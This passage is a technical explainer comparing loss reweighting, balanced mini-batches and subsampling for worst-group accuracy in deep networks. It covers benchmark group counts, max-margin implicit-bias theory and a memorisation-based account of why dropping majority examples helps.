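# Reweighting versus subsampling for fairness: when dropping training examples beats importance weighting in deep learning

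## Groups, imbalance and the ways to rebalance training data

Reweighting and subsampling are two ways to correct a machine-learning model for imbalance in its training data. When some kinds of example are rare, a model can be accurate overall and still fail on most of the rare ones. If the rare examples are people of one sex, ethnicity or religion, the failure is a fairness problem. Reweighting gives each rare example more influence on training. Subsampling discards common examples until every kind has an equal share. Both methods are older than deep learning, and statisticians had good reason to prefer reweighting because it uses all the data. Experiments on deep neural networks since about 2019 have cast doubt on that preference.

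Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. It was right on 94.8% of test images overall, but on only 41.1% of those from the group it classified worst. Blond men are the rarest group in the dataset, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that large networks err most on this group.

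The make-up of the data largely explains this. Only 2.0% of the men in the training set are blond, against 24.2% of the women, so a model that labels every man "not blond" is correct for 98% of them. Blond men are also less than 1% of all images, so a model could misclassify every one of them and lose less than a percentage point of average accuracy on a test set with the same group proportions.

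### Groups and worst-group error

In this literature, a *group* is the set of examples that share a label and an attribute value. CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, has two labels (blond, not blond) and an attribute with two values (female, male), so it has four groups. *Majority groups* have many training examples and *minority groups* have few. Gender is a *spurious attribute* here because it correlates with the label in the training data without determining it. A *core feature*, such as hair colour, predicts the label in every group.

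The usual measure of success is *worst-group accuracy*, the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Its complement is the worst-group error:

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}(\theta)=\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\mid g}\big[\ell_{0\text{-}1}(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its label and $g$ for a group. The loss $\ell_{0\text{-}1}$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. One computes the error rate in each group separately and reports the highest, regardless of the group's size. For the classifier above, it is 58.9%.

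In ordinary training it does. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) picks the parameters with the smallest average loss over all $N$ training examples:

$$\hat R_{\mathrm{ERM}}(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{N}\,\hat L_g(\theta)$$

In the second form, $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$ and $\hat L_g$ is their mean loss. The coefficient on each group's mean loss is proportional to the group's size, and for blond men it is 0.0085.

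A network is *overparameterised* if it has enough parameters to fit every training example, and it *interpolates* if it reaches zero error on the training set. An overparameterised network may not interpolate if training stops early or a strong penalty discourages large parameters. The hair-colour network nearly interpolated, with training accuracy of 100.0% on average and 99.9% in the worst group. It had fitted the blond men in its training set, but that accuracy did not carry over to new blond men.

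### Four benchmarks

Much of the evidence on rebalancing comes from four datasets. They were still the standard set in December 2025, when Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) used them in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) counted the groups in each dataset and found large group imbalances in all four and large label imbalances in three.

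CelebA is the more natural of the two image datasets, because nobody arranged its correlation between hair colour and gender. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto land backgrounds (forest) or water backgrounds (ocean or lake) from another. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds (all the rest), and the background is the spurious attribute. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird has the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each kind appears equally often on both backgrounds, because there would otherwise be too few examples of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. Papers therefore usually reweight the average test accuracy to match the training proportions. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*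 that some of the labels are wrong, but they and most others use the uncorrected version so that results stay comparable.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
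| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

The Waterbirds rows differ from those that Idrissi and colleagues printed. Their table has 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water, swapping both the birds and the backgrounds. The dataset's creators list the 56 images as waterbirds on land, and *ExMap* (2024) gives the same split as the table above. LaBonte and colleagues also treat landbirds as the larger class, by 3.31 to 1. The error changes which bird is rarer but not the four group sizes, so weights computed from those sizes are still correct.

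The other two benchmarks are text datasets. MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence. The crowd workers who wrote these second sentences often used a negation word to write a contradiction, so 76.1% of the pairs with a negation are contradictions, compared with 30.0% of those without. The smallest of the six groups, entailments with a negation, has 1,521 examples. MultiNLI is the only one of the four benchmarks whose labels are balanced from the start.

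CivilComments contains online comments that a model classifies as toxic or non-toxic. Its attribute records whether a comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim or another religion. In the training set, 16.4% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest. The imbalance is milder than in other datasets, and the smallest group (toxic comments with no identity mention) still has 12,731 examples. Some papers keep the eight identities separate instead of merging them into one attribute, so their worst-group figures refer to different groups and can't be compared directly with those from the merged version.

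### Three ways to rebalance

Suppose that every group should count equally, whatever its size. With $m$ groups, the quantity to minimise is then the balanced loss, the plain average of the group losses:

$$\hat L_{\mathrm{bal}}(\theta)=\frac1m\sum_{g}\hat L_g(\theta)$$

*Loss weighting*, also known as importance weighting or reweighting, multiplies the loss of each example by a factor that depends on its group. The usual factor is the inverse of the group's share of the data. Dividing by the number of groups as well gives $w_g = N/(m\,n_g)$, which has an average of 1 over the training set. Substituting it into the ERM objective gives

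$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{g(i)}\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\cdot\frac{N}{m\,n_g}\,\hat L_g(\theta)=\hat L_{\mathrm{bal}}(\theta)$$

where $g(i)$ is the group of example $i$. The group sizes cancel. On CelebA a blond man receives a weight of 162,770 / (4 × 1,387) = 29.3 and a non-blond woman 162,770 / (4 × 71,629) = 0.57, so one photograph of a blond man counts for about 52 of non-blond women.

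*Subsampling* (also undersampling) changes the dataset but not the loss. It randomly discards examples from the larger groups once, before training, until every group is the size of the smallest. On CelebA, this keeps 1,387 images from each of the four groups, or 5,548 out of 162,770 (3.4%). On Waterbirds, it keeps 224 out of 4,795.

*Balanced mini-batches* (resampling) keep the whole dataset but change how often each example is drawn. Each draw for a small training batch picks a group with equal probability, then a random example from that group. Over as many draws as CelebA has training images, each image of a blond man is drawn about 29 times on average and each image of a non-blond woman 0.57 times. These average counts match the loss weights used in reweighting.

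| CelebA group | Loss weight | Share kept by subsampling | Expected images in an ordinary batch of 128 | In a balanced batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 0.57 | 1.9% | 56.3 | 32 |
| Non-blond men | 0.61 | 2.1% | 52.6 | 32 |
| Blond women | 1.78 | 6.1% | 18.0 | 32 |
| Blond men | 29.3 | 100% | 1.1 | 32 |

All three methods are meant to minimize the same balanced loss, $\hat L_{\mathrm{bal}}(\theta)$. Weighting computes it exactly on the training set. With balanced mini-batches, the expected loss of a single draw is $\sum_g \frac1m \hat L_g(\theta) = \hat L_{\mathrm{bal}}(\theta)$. Subsampling keeps a random subset of each group, and the mean loss over that subset equals the group's mean loss in expectation, so the expected loss on the reduced dataset is also $\hat L_{\mathrm{bal}}(\theta)$.

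That last step holds for a model $\theta$ fixed in advance, but training chooses $\theta$ to fit the particular examples it is given. A network trained on 5,548 photographs can therefore end up quite different from one trained on 162,770. LaBonte and colleagues found that in practice weighting and balanced mini-batches behaved much alike over the course of training, while subsampling behaved differently from both.

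Papers name these methods inconsistently, which can mislead readers who compare their results. LaBonte and colleagues call subsampling "subsetting" and balanced mini-batches "upsampling". Idrissi and colleagues use "reweighting" to mean changing the sampling probabilities, so their reweighting results are for balanced mini-batches. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) likewise implemented their importance-weighting baseline by sampling each group with equal probability.

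Each method can balance either groups or classes. *Group balancing*, described above, equalises every combination of label and attribute, so it requires the attribute of each training example. *Class balancing* equalises only the labels. On CelebA it would give blond men and blond women the same weight, 3.4, so blond men would remain as rare among blond people as before. Many comparisons also include a more elaborate method, *group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the training loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, so the emphasis shifts between groups during training.

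### The classical case for weights

The factor $N/(m\,n_g)$ is an instance of a general device. Let the training examples follow a density $p_{\mathrm{tr}}$ and the population of interest a density $p_{\mathrm{te}}$. Weighting each loss by the ratio of the two gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{tr}}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\mathrm{te}}}{p_{\mathrm{tr}}}\,\ell\right]=\int \frac{p_{\mathrm{te}}}{p_{\mathrm{tr}}}\,\ell\;p_{\mathrm{tr}}=\int \ell\;p_{\mathrm{te}}=\mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{te}}}[\ell]$$

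so that, for a fixed model, the weighted loss on the training data is an unbiased estimate of the loss in the target population. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace this identity through a long list of applications. If the target is a population with $m$ equally common groups, each group has probability $1/m$ there and $n_g/N$ in training, and the ratio is the weight used above. The argument assumes that each group looks the same inside both populations and differs only in how common it is.

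Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that the value of such weights depends on whether the model can represent the true relationship. A straight line fitted to a curve, for example, will be accurate where the training points are dense and wrong elsewhere, and weights can move the accuracy to where it matters. The density ratio is the best weight for a model that is too simple in this way as the sample grows, while equal weights are best for a model that can represent the true curve, since it can learn that curve from any region with enough data. At moderate sample sizes, the best weights lie between equal weights and the density ratio.

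Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) argue in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* that using a more flexible model does not remove the need for importance weights. Very complex models have a huge variance, meaning that their predictions change greatly from one training sample to another, so in practice one has to settle for a model "complex enough but not too complex". Even the cross-validation used to choose that model is biased without importance weights.

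By this reasoning, subsampling looks worse than weighting because it estimates the same loss from less data. In CelebA, if losses vary equally within every group, the weighted estimate of a fixed model's balanced loss is as precise as one from about 20,000 images divided evenly among the groups, while subsampling leaves 5,548. The gap is smaller than the 157,222 discarded photographs suggest, because most of the noise comes from the 1,387 blond men, whom both methods keep. However, weighting can be unstable in small samples, where a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the fit. Shimodaira's remedy was to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half reduces the ratio between the weights of a blond man and a non-blond woman from 52 to about 7, but introduces some bias. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) note that earlier work on imbalanced data had found reweighting typically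 at least as effective as subsampling.

A deep network does not fit this scheme well. A ResNet-50 that correctly classifies nearly all of 162,770 training photographs is far from "not too complex". It can fit the blond men without fitting the majority any worse, so weights have little effect. Yet it still fails on blond men it has not seen, so it does not behave like Shimodaira's correct model either. In this regime, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) obtained a lower worst-group error by training on the 5,548 photographs that subsampling keeps than by weighting the full set.

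## Find out whether the model will fit every training example, and what that does to loss weights

Loss weights determine how a model trades off errors on some training examples against errors on others. A network that fits every training example (interpolates) has no such trade-off to make, so the choice between weights and subsampling depends first on whether the network will reach that point.

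Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed the effect of fitting every training example by varying model size while keeping the group weights the same. On CelebA, they trained a ResNet-10 at widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest version misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. Versions wide enough to reach zero training error misclassified more than 60% of their worst group in testing. On Waterbirds, they fitted logistic regressions to random features computed from the images. The best model used 90 features and had a worst-group error of 17.7% in training and 26.6% in testing, while no model with zero training error had a worst-group test error below 42.4%. Average test error fell as the models grew, so anyone choosing a model by average error alone would have picked a larger one.

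Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) report in *Thumb on the Scale* that loss weighting is optimal when there are far more examples than parameters, but fails to equalise accuracy across classes when an overparameterised model can separate the training classes.

### How to tell

The most direct evidence is the training error of each group at the end of the planned run. Average training error is a poor substitute, because a small group barely affects it. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) recorded both figures for networks trained by ordinary ERM:

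| Dataset and training regime | Average training accuracy | Worst-group training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, default settings | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 penalty | 97.6% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 86.2% | 7.1% |
| CelebA, default settings | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| CelebA, strong L2 penalty | 95.7% | 40.4% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 91.3% | 14.2% |
| MultiNLI, default settings | 99.9% | 99.9% |
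| MultiNLI, early stopping | 91.5% | 78.6% |

An average of 97.6% on Waterbirds looks close to a complete fit, but that network got almost two thirds of its worst group wrong.

A model can fit nearly every training example even with regularisation. The default image runs did so with batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside a network) and an L2 penalty (which adds a multiple of the parameters' squared length to the loss). The text model did so with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The L2 penalties that prevented a complete fit were 1,000 times the default on CelebA and 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds.

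The number of epochs, or passes through the training data, also matters, because weights that work in a short run may stop working in a longer one. Practitioners often train image models to convergence but usually fine-tune the language model BERT for only three or four epochs.

Weights can keep affecting a model's predictions after training error reaches zero. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) reports experiments in which differently weighted models began to make similar predictions only long after they had fitted the training set perfectly. A more direct test of whether weights still matter is to train the network with two very different sets of weights, train it again with equal weights and two random seeds, and count how often each pair disagrees on held-out examples in each group. If the weights cause no more disagreement than the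 seeds do, they have lost their effect.

### Logistic loss: a weight becomes a fixed shift

A simple derivation shows why loss weights lose their effect for a linear classifier with score $\theta\cdot x$ and labels $y=\pm1$. The margin of example $i$, $m_i=y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i$, is positive when the classifier is right. When the margin is large, the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m_i})$, is very close to $e^{-m_i}$.

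Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some $\theta$ makes every margin positive. Doubling that $\theta$ doubles every margin and lowers the loss, however large $\theta$ already is, so no finite $\theta$ minimises the loss. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that gradient descent therefore drives the loss to zero while the length of $\theta$ and every margin grow without limit. The predicted labels depend only on the direction in which $\theta$ ends up pointing.

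A positive weight $w_i$ enters the loss as

$$w_i\,e^{-m_i}=e^{-(m_i-\log w_i)}$$

which is the same as subtracting $\log w_i$ from the margin. On CelebA, the 52-to-1 ratio between the weights of a blond man and a non-blond woman amounts to a difference of 3.9 in margin. That is a lot when margins are around 2 and very little when they are around 100.

A short proof by Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, identifies the limit, and it carries over to unequal weights in a few lines. Take two directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1 that both separate the data, and let their smallest margins be $\gamma_u>\gamma_v>0$. Stretch both to length $t$. With the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, the total weighted loss of $tu$ is at most $(\sum_i w_i)\,e^{-t\gamma_u}$, because no example has a margin below $t\gamma_u$. The loss of $tv$ is at least $w_{\min}\,e^{-t\gamma_v}$, because at least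 one example has a margin of exactly $t\gamma_v$ and no weight is smaller than $w_{\min}$. So $u$ has the lower loss as soon as

$$t>\frac{\log\!\big(\sum_i w_i/w_{\min}\big)}{\gamma_u-\gamma_v}$$

With equal weights the numerator is the logarithm of the number of examples, which is 12.0 for a dataset of CelebA's size. With CelebA's group weights it is 12.6. The weights barely change the length at which the larger margin is certain to win, and beyond that length they cannot reverse the order. The direction that beats all others in the end is the max-margin classifier, whose formula contains no weights:

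$$\theta_{\mathrm{MM}}=\arg\max_{\|\theta\|=1}\;\min_i\;y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i$$

Rosset and colleagues derived this limit for models with an L2 penalty that shrinks to zero. Soudry and colleagues showed that gradient descent reaches it with no penalty at all. The gradient is a sum of terms proportional to $e^{-m_i}$, so as margins grow the examples with the smallest margins contribute almost all of it. These examples, the *support vectors*, are the ones nearest the boundary, and they alone determine the final direction. After $t$ steps the parameters have the form

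$$\theta(t)=\hat\theta\,\log t+\rho(t)$$

where $\hat\theta$ points in the max-margin direction and, for almost every dataset, $\rho(t)$ stays bounded. If one repeats their calculation with weights, each weight appears only as a term $\log w_i$ inside $\rho$. The first term keeps growing and swamps it.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved the weighted version directly. For weights between $1/M$ and $M$, they bounded the distance between the current direction and the max-margin direction by a constant times

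$$\frac{\log n+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,w)+M}{\gamma^*\,\log t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $\gamma^*$ is the largest achievable margin, and $p^*$ gives each example's share in determining the max-margin boundary. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the weights, rescaled to sum to 1, are from those shares. Weights can therefore affect how fast the model converges to the max-margin boundary, but they don't change which boundary it converges to. Putting more weight on the examples near the boundary speeds up convergence.

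Whether the max-margin classifier treats a minority group badly depends on the data. If it does, positive weights cannot correct this in the limit.

### A two-point example

The smallest possible case shows both the fading and its pace. Put one minority example at $x=+1$ with label $+1$ and weight $W=100$, and one majority example at $x=-1$ with label $-1$ and weight 1. The model is $ax+b$ and the loss is exponential:

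$$L(a,b)=100\,e^{-(a+b)}+e^{-(a-b)}=e^{-a}\big(100\,e^{-b}+e^{b}\big)$$

For any fixed slope $a$, the best $b$ solves $e^{2b}=100$, so $b=\tfrac12\log 100\approx2.3$ regardless of $a$. The decision boundary is where $ax+b=0$, at $x=-b/a$.

| Slope $a$ | Margin of the minority point | Margin of the majority point | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | −1.3 | −2.3 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 7.7 | −0.23 |
| 100 | 102.3 | 97.7 | −0.023 |

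With the slope held at 1, the weight pushes the boundary past the majority point, so the model misclassifies that point while fitting the heavier one. At a slope of 10, the model classifies both points correctly, and the weight changes only the labels of new points between −0.23 and 0. At a slope of 100, the boundary is almost at the midpoint, where an unweighted model would put it even at a slope of 1.

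A penalty or an early end to training keeps the slope small, which is why both can restore the effect of weights. Without them the slope grows, but slowly. If training starts from $a=b=0$ and takes small steps, the equations solve exactly:

$$e^{2a}=(1+200\,t)(1+2\,t)$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. The slope reaches 10 at $t\approx1{,}100$, or about 11,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. It reaches 100 at $t\approx10^{42}$, which no one will ever run. Soudry and colleagues found the same contrast in general: the loss falls roughly as $1/t$, but the direction approaches its limit only as $1/\log t$. A real training run stops somewhere along this path, with some of the weights' influence left.

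### Squared loss: the same fit from the same start

The squared loss has a finite minimum, so the parameters do not run off to infinity, but weights still lose their effect. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, start from the gradient step for a linear model:

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_i q_i^{(t)}\big(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i-y_i\big)\,x_i$$

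Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $q_i^{(t)}$ is the weight of example $i$ at step $t$. Every step adds multiples of the training inputs $x_i$ to the parameters. The weights change the size of those multiples but cannot add a new direction. If the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as examples, exactly one reachable parameter vector fits every label. Any run that brings the training error to zero ends at that vector.

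A linear model can fit the single training example $x=(1,1)$ with target 2 exactly using the parameters $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ or $(1,1)$. Gradient descent can move the parameters only along the direction $(1,1)$, so the data and the starting point determine where it ends. From $(0,0)$ it ends at $(1,1)$, whether the example's weight is 1 or 100. From $(1,0)$ it ends at $(1.5,\,0.5)$, again under any positive weight.

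The argument holds even if the weights change during training, so it covers group DRO as well as fixed weights. Zhai and colleagues call the whole family *generalized reweighting*. They proved that the training error reaches zero when the learning rate is small enough and every weight converges to a positive constant. When they trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits (five zeros and a one), ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

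Their extension to neural networks has stricter assumptions:

- The network is fully connected and extremely wide, and its activation function is smooth, which excludes the common ReLU.
- The weights of its last layer start at zero.
- Training uses gradient descent with a small learning rate, and it continues without early stopping.
- The gradients of the network's output at the training examples are linearly independent at the start.

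Such a network stays close to a linear model throughout training, so the argument about reachable points applies approximately. The gap between the weighted and unweighted networks shrinks towards zero as the width grows.

An L2 penalty breaks the equivalence in principle, but Zhai and colleagues showed that a weak one has little effect. If the penalised network still gets its training loss below $\epsilon$, its outputs differ from those of the unpenalised ERM network by order $\sqrt\epsilon$, plus a finite-width error. This is a reason to check the training error before the penalty coefficient, because a penalty too weak to stop the network fitting the training set is also too weak to make the loss weights matter.

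### What happened in trained networks

Byrd and Lipton tested whether ordinary networks behave as the linear theory predicts. Their main experiment used photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images, with 5,000 training images per class. They trained a convolutional network for 1,000 epochs under 17 class weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other, and repeated each with nine random seeds. Because the classes were balanced, any effective weighting should have shifted predictions towards the class with the larger weight.

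Early in training, the share of test images labelled "dog" depended on the weights, but by the end it had no clear relation to them. The same held for images of the other eight CIFAR-10 classes and for random noise. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% agreement among random seeds under one weighting. The two figures are not quite comparable, because each weighting's label was a majority vote over its nine seeds, and voting removes some noise. Even so, changing the weight by a factor of thousands had no visibly larger effect than changing the seed.

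One objection is that weighting shouldn't matter in this task, because each photograph shows either a cat or a dog, so a perfect classifier is the same under every weighting. Byrd and Lipton therefore flipped 5% of the training labels in each class. A clear photograph of a cat then has a 5% chance of being labelled "dog", so if dogs are weighted more than 19:1 over cats, the ideal classifier under the weighted loss would label everything "dog". But the networks could still fit the noisy training set, and the weights still had little effect on their predictions.

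The result also held for text. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, without an L2 penalty, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Under the more extreme weights, the share of pairs it labelled as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle, so the weights would still have affected its predictions after the usual three or four epochs.

In another experiment, Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cat images or some of the dog images to create an imbalance, then gave the other class a correspondingly smaller weight. Removing images shifted the model's predictions towards the class that was now larger, and the compensating weights did not shift them back. Byrd and Lipton suggested that subsampling might be an alternative to weighting when the training set is large. Their evidence for this is indirect, because they used subsampling only to create an imbalance and did not test whether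 it could correct one. They also studied only classes, and measured shares of predictions instead of worst-group accuracy.

Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated much of this on a smaller scale, with weights from 128:1 to 1:128, 500 epochs and three seeds. The cat-and-dog result held up, and by about epoch 230 the networks labelled half of the test images "dog" under every weighting. As in the original study, an L2 penalty restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout did not.

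When Vo trained on imbalanced CIFAR-10 classes, weights did not correct the predictions even with the L2 penalty, so a penalty that works in one setting may not work in another. Weights did help on imbalanced two-dimensional data shaped like two interlocking moons, including in a small neural network that could separate the classes. Slow convergence may explain this. When a wide gap separates the classes, many boundaries fit the training data, and 10,000 epochs may be too few for the boundary to get close to its limit. Vo also tested weights for subtypes within a class, but that test is uninformative because all the models scored about 50% on a two-way choice.

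Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, still start from the general finding that weights help early in training but do not change its final phase in overparameterised networks. In the simplified network model they analyse, weighted and unweighted training learn the classes in different orders but end at the same solution.

### Where the theory stops

The theorems are much narrower than the experiments. The max-margin limit holds for linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss on separable data. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) extended this result to linear networks of any depth and showed that the limit fails for losses that decay too slowly as the margin grows.

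Soudry and colleagues point out that this limit is specific to gradient descent and that adaptive methods such as Adam change it. In *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier*, Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004) found a different max-margin solution for boosting, which builds a classifier from many simple rules. This solution fixes the sum of the parameters' absolute values instead of their Euclidean length. Even so, Byrd and Lipton saw the effect of loss weights fade under Adam too.

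Xu and colleagues studied homogeneous nonlinear networks, such as ReLU networks without bias terms, in which multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. They showed that as an L2-type penalty shrinks to zero, the best such network reaches the largest possible normalised margin regardless of the loss weights. However, several different networks may attain that margin, and their predictions on new examples may differ. Zhai and colleagues could not extend their wide-network theorem to the unpenalised logistic loss, because the parameters grow until the network no longer resembles a linear model.

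Whether the weights have a lasting effect also depends on separability. Xu and colleagues showed that when a linear model can separate only part of the data, the weights have a permanent effect on the part it cannot separate. For example, the boundary of Vo's logistic regression on the balanced moons still depended on the weights after 10,000 epochs.

Batch normalisation is the most awkward exception, because so many image networks use it. Byrd and Lipton found that a ResNet with batch normalisation still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs, while the same network without it behaved like their plain convolutional network. They could not explain the difference. Batch normalisation limits the growth of signals in the inner layers, but the final layer's parameters still became large. A result from Sagawa and colleagues (2019) also fits the theory poorly. With default settings on Waterbirds,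 ERM and group DRO both reached 100% training accuracy in every group, yet their worst-group test accuracies were 60.0% and 76.9% respectively. On CelebA both scored 41.1%. A perfect fit is therefore a strong warning that weights may do little, but confirming this requires comparing runs with different weights.

All of these limits also require positive weights. Subsampling gives most majority examples a weight of zero, which removes them from the loss. If any of the removed examples were among those nearest the boundary, the max-margin classifier can change.

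## Drop majority examples: the procedure and why it changes what is learned

An interpolating network must fit the same examples whether or not the loss is weighted, whereas subsampling gives it a much smaller set with a different mix of groups. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) explain the benefit of subsampling by the number of examples a network has to memorise under each way of solving the task. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, explain it by outliers, which are more extreme in a large group than in a small one.

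### The procedure

1. Sort the training examples into groups and count them.
2. Keep every example of the smallest group.
3. From each other group, draw the same number at random, without replacement, and discard the rest.
4. Train on what remains with the ordinary average loss.

In symbols, if $D_g$ is the set of training examples in group $g$, the new dataset is

$$D^{\mathrm{ss}}=\bigcup_g D^{\mathrm{ss}}_g,\qquad D^{\mathrm{ss}}_g\subseteq D_g,\qquad |D^{\mathrm{ss}}_g|=\min_{g'}|D_{g'}|$$

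On Waterbirds, the procedure keeps all 56 images of waterbirds on land and draws 56 images from each of the other three groups. The loss then needs no weights, because the groups are the same size and every inverse-share weight is 1. The validation and test sets keep all their examples.

Subsampling draws the majority examples only once. If they were redrawn every epoch, the network would see all of them over a long run and would again have to fit them all. That would be closer to balanced mini-batches than to subsampling.

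A smaller dataset also means fewer training steps per epoch, so the number of epochs has to rise. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained for 50 epochs on the full data and 500 on the subsampled data. At their batch size of 128, that is about 64,000 steps and 22,000 steps respectively, so the subsampled networks still took only about a third as many. Anyone who kept to 50 epochs on the subsampled data would stop after about 2,200 steps and might blame subsampling for poor results caused by too little training. Worst-group error also fluctuated from one epoch to the next, so they reported its average over the last ten epochs.

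The simplest way to drop majority examples is at random, but this requires a group label for every training example. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, select examples by difficulty, without group labels. On Waterbirds, they train one network with extra weight on the examples it learns most easily, which pushes it to rely on the background, and then a second network that corrects for the first one's predictions. The losses an example accumulates in the two networks give separate difficulty scores for its background and its bird. With a single score, an ordinary bird could look difficult just because its background is unusual. Ordinary training on the 10% of Waterbirds they selected raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33% over standard ERM.

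### The cost of memorising an example

In a talk on their work, Sagawa and colleagues reported a Waterbirds model's test errors by group. The model misclassified 40% of waterbirds on land and 21% of landbirds on water, but only 5% of waterbirds on water and 0.4% of landbirds on land, so its mistakes largely followed the background. A network can make such mistakes on new images even after fitting all 56 training images of waterbirds on land. It must then be classifying those 56 by details that do not carry over to other birds, which Sagawa and colleagues call *memorising*.

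Size alone does not force a network into this solution. A wide network could learn the same general pattern as a narrow one and memorise only the examples that the pattern gets wrong. To see why training ends up elsewhere, Sagawa and colleagues built a linear model in which memorising has a measurable cost. The label $y$ and the attribute $a$ are each $+1$ or $-1$. They agree in the majority groups and disagree in the minority groups. Each input has three parts:

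$$x_{\mathrm{core}}\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma_{\mathrm{core}}^2),\qquad x_{\mathrm{spu}}\sim\mathcal N(a,\sigma_{\mathrm{spu}}^2),\qquad x_{\mathrm{noise}}\sim\mathcal N\!\Big(0,\tfrac{\sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}^2}{N}I_N\Big)$$

The core feature is a noisy version of the label, and the spurious feature is a noisy version of the attribute. The $N$ noise features carry no information about the label or the attribute. When $N$ is much larger than the number of examples $n$, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about $\sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}^2$.

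Adding $\alpha_i$ times the noise vector of example $i$ to a linear model's parameters changes that example's score by about $\alpha_i\sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}^2$ and hardly changes the score of any other example, whether in the training set or new. The model can therefore correct its prediction on any single training example without learning anything general.

The correction makes the parameter vector longer. Raising one example's margin by an amount $c$ takes $\alpha_i=\pm c/\sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}^2$ and adds $c^2/\sigma_{\mathrm{noise}}^2$ to the squared length. This matters because the max-margin classifier, which gradient descent approaches with or without loss weights, has an equivalent description as the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1:

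$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w\cdot x_i\ge 1\ \text{ for all } i$$

Among all the ways to fit the training set, the shortest vector will tend to be one that memorises few examples.

### Why removing majority examples reverses the preference

If a training set has 2,700 majority and 300 minority examples, a spurious feature with almost no noise, and a core feature with $\sigma_{\mathrm{core}}=1$, the core feature has the wrong sign for 16% of examples in every group.

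A classifier that relies on the spurious feature gets all 2,700 majority examples right and has to memorise the 300 minority ones. A classifier that relies on the core feature gets about 16% of all 3,000 examples wrong and has to memorise those roughly 476. Relying on the spurious feature therefore requires less memorisation, although that feature is useless on the minority groups.

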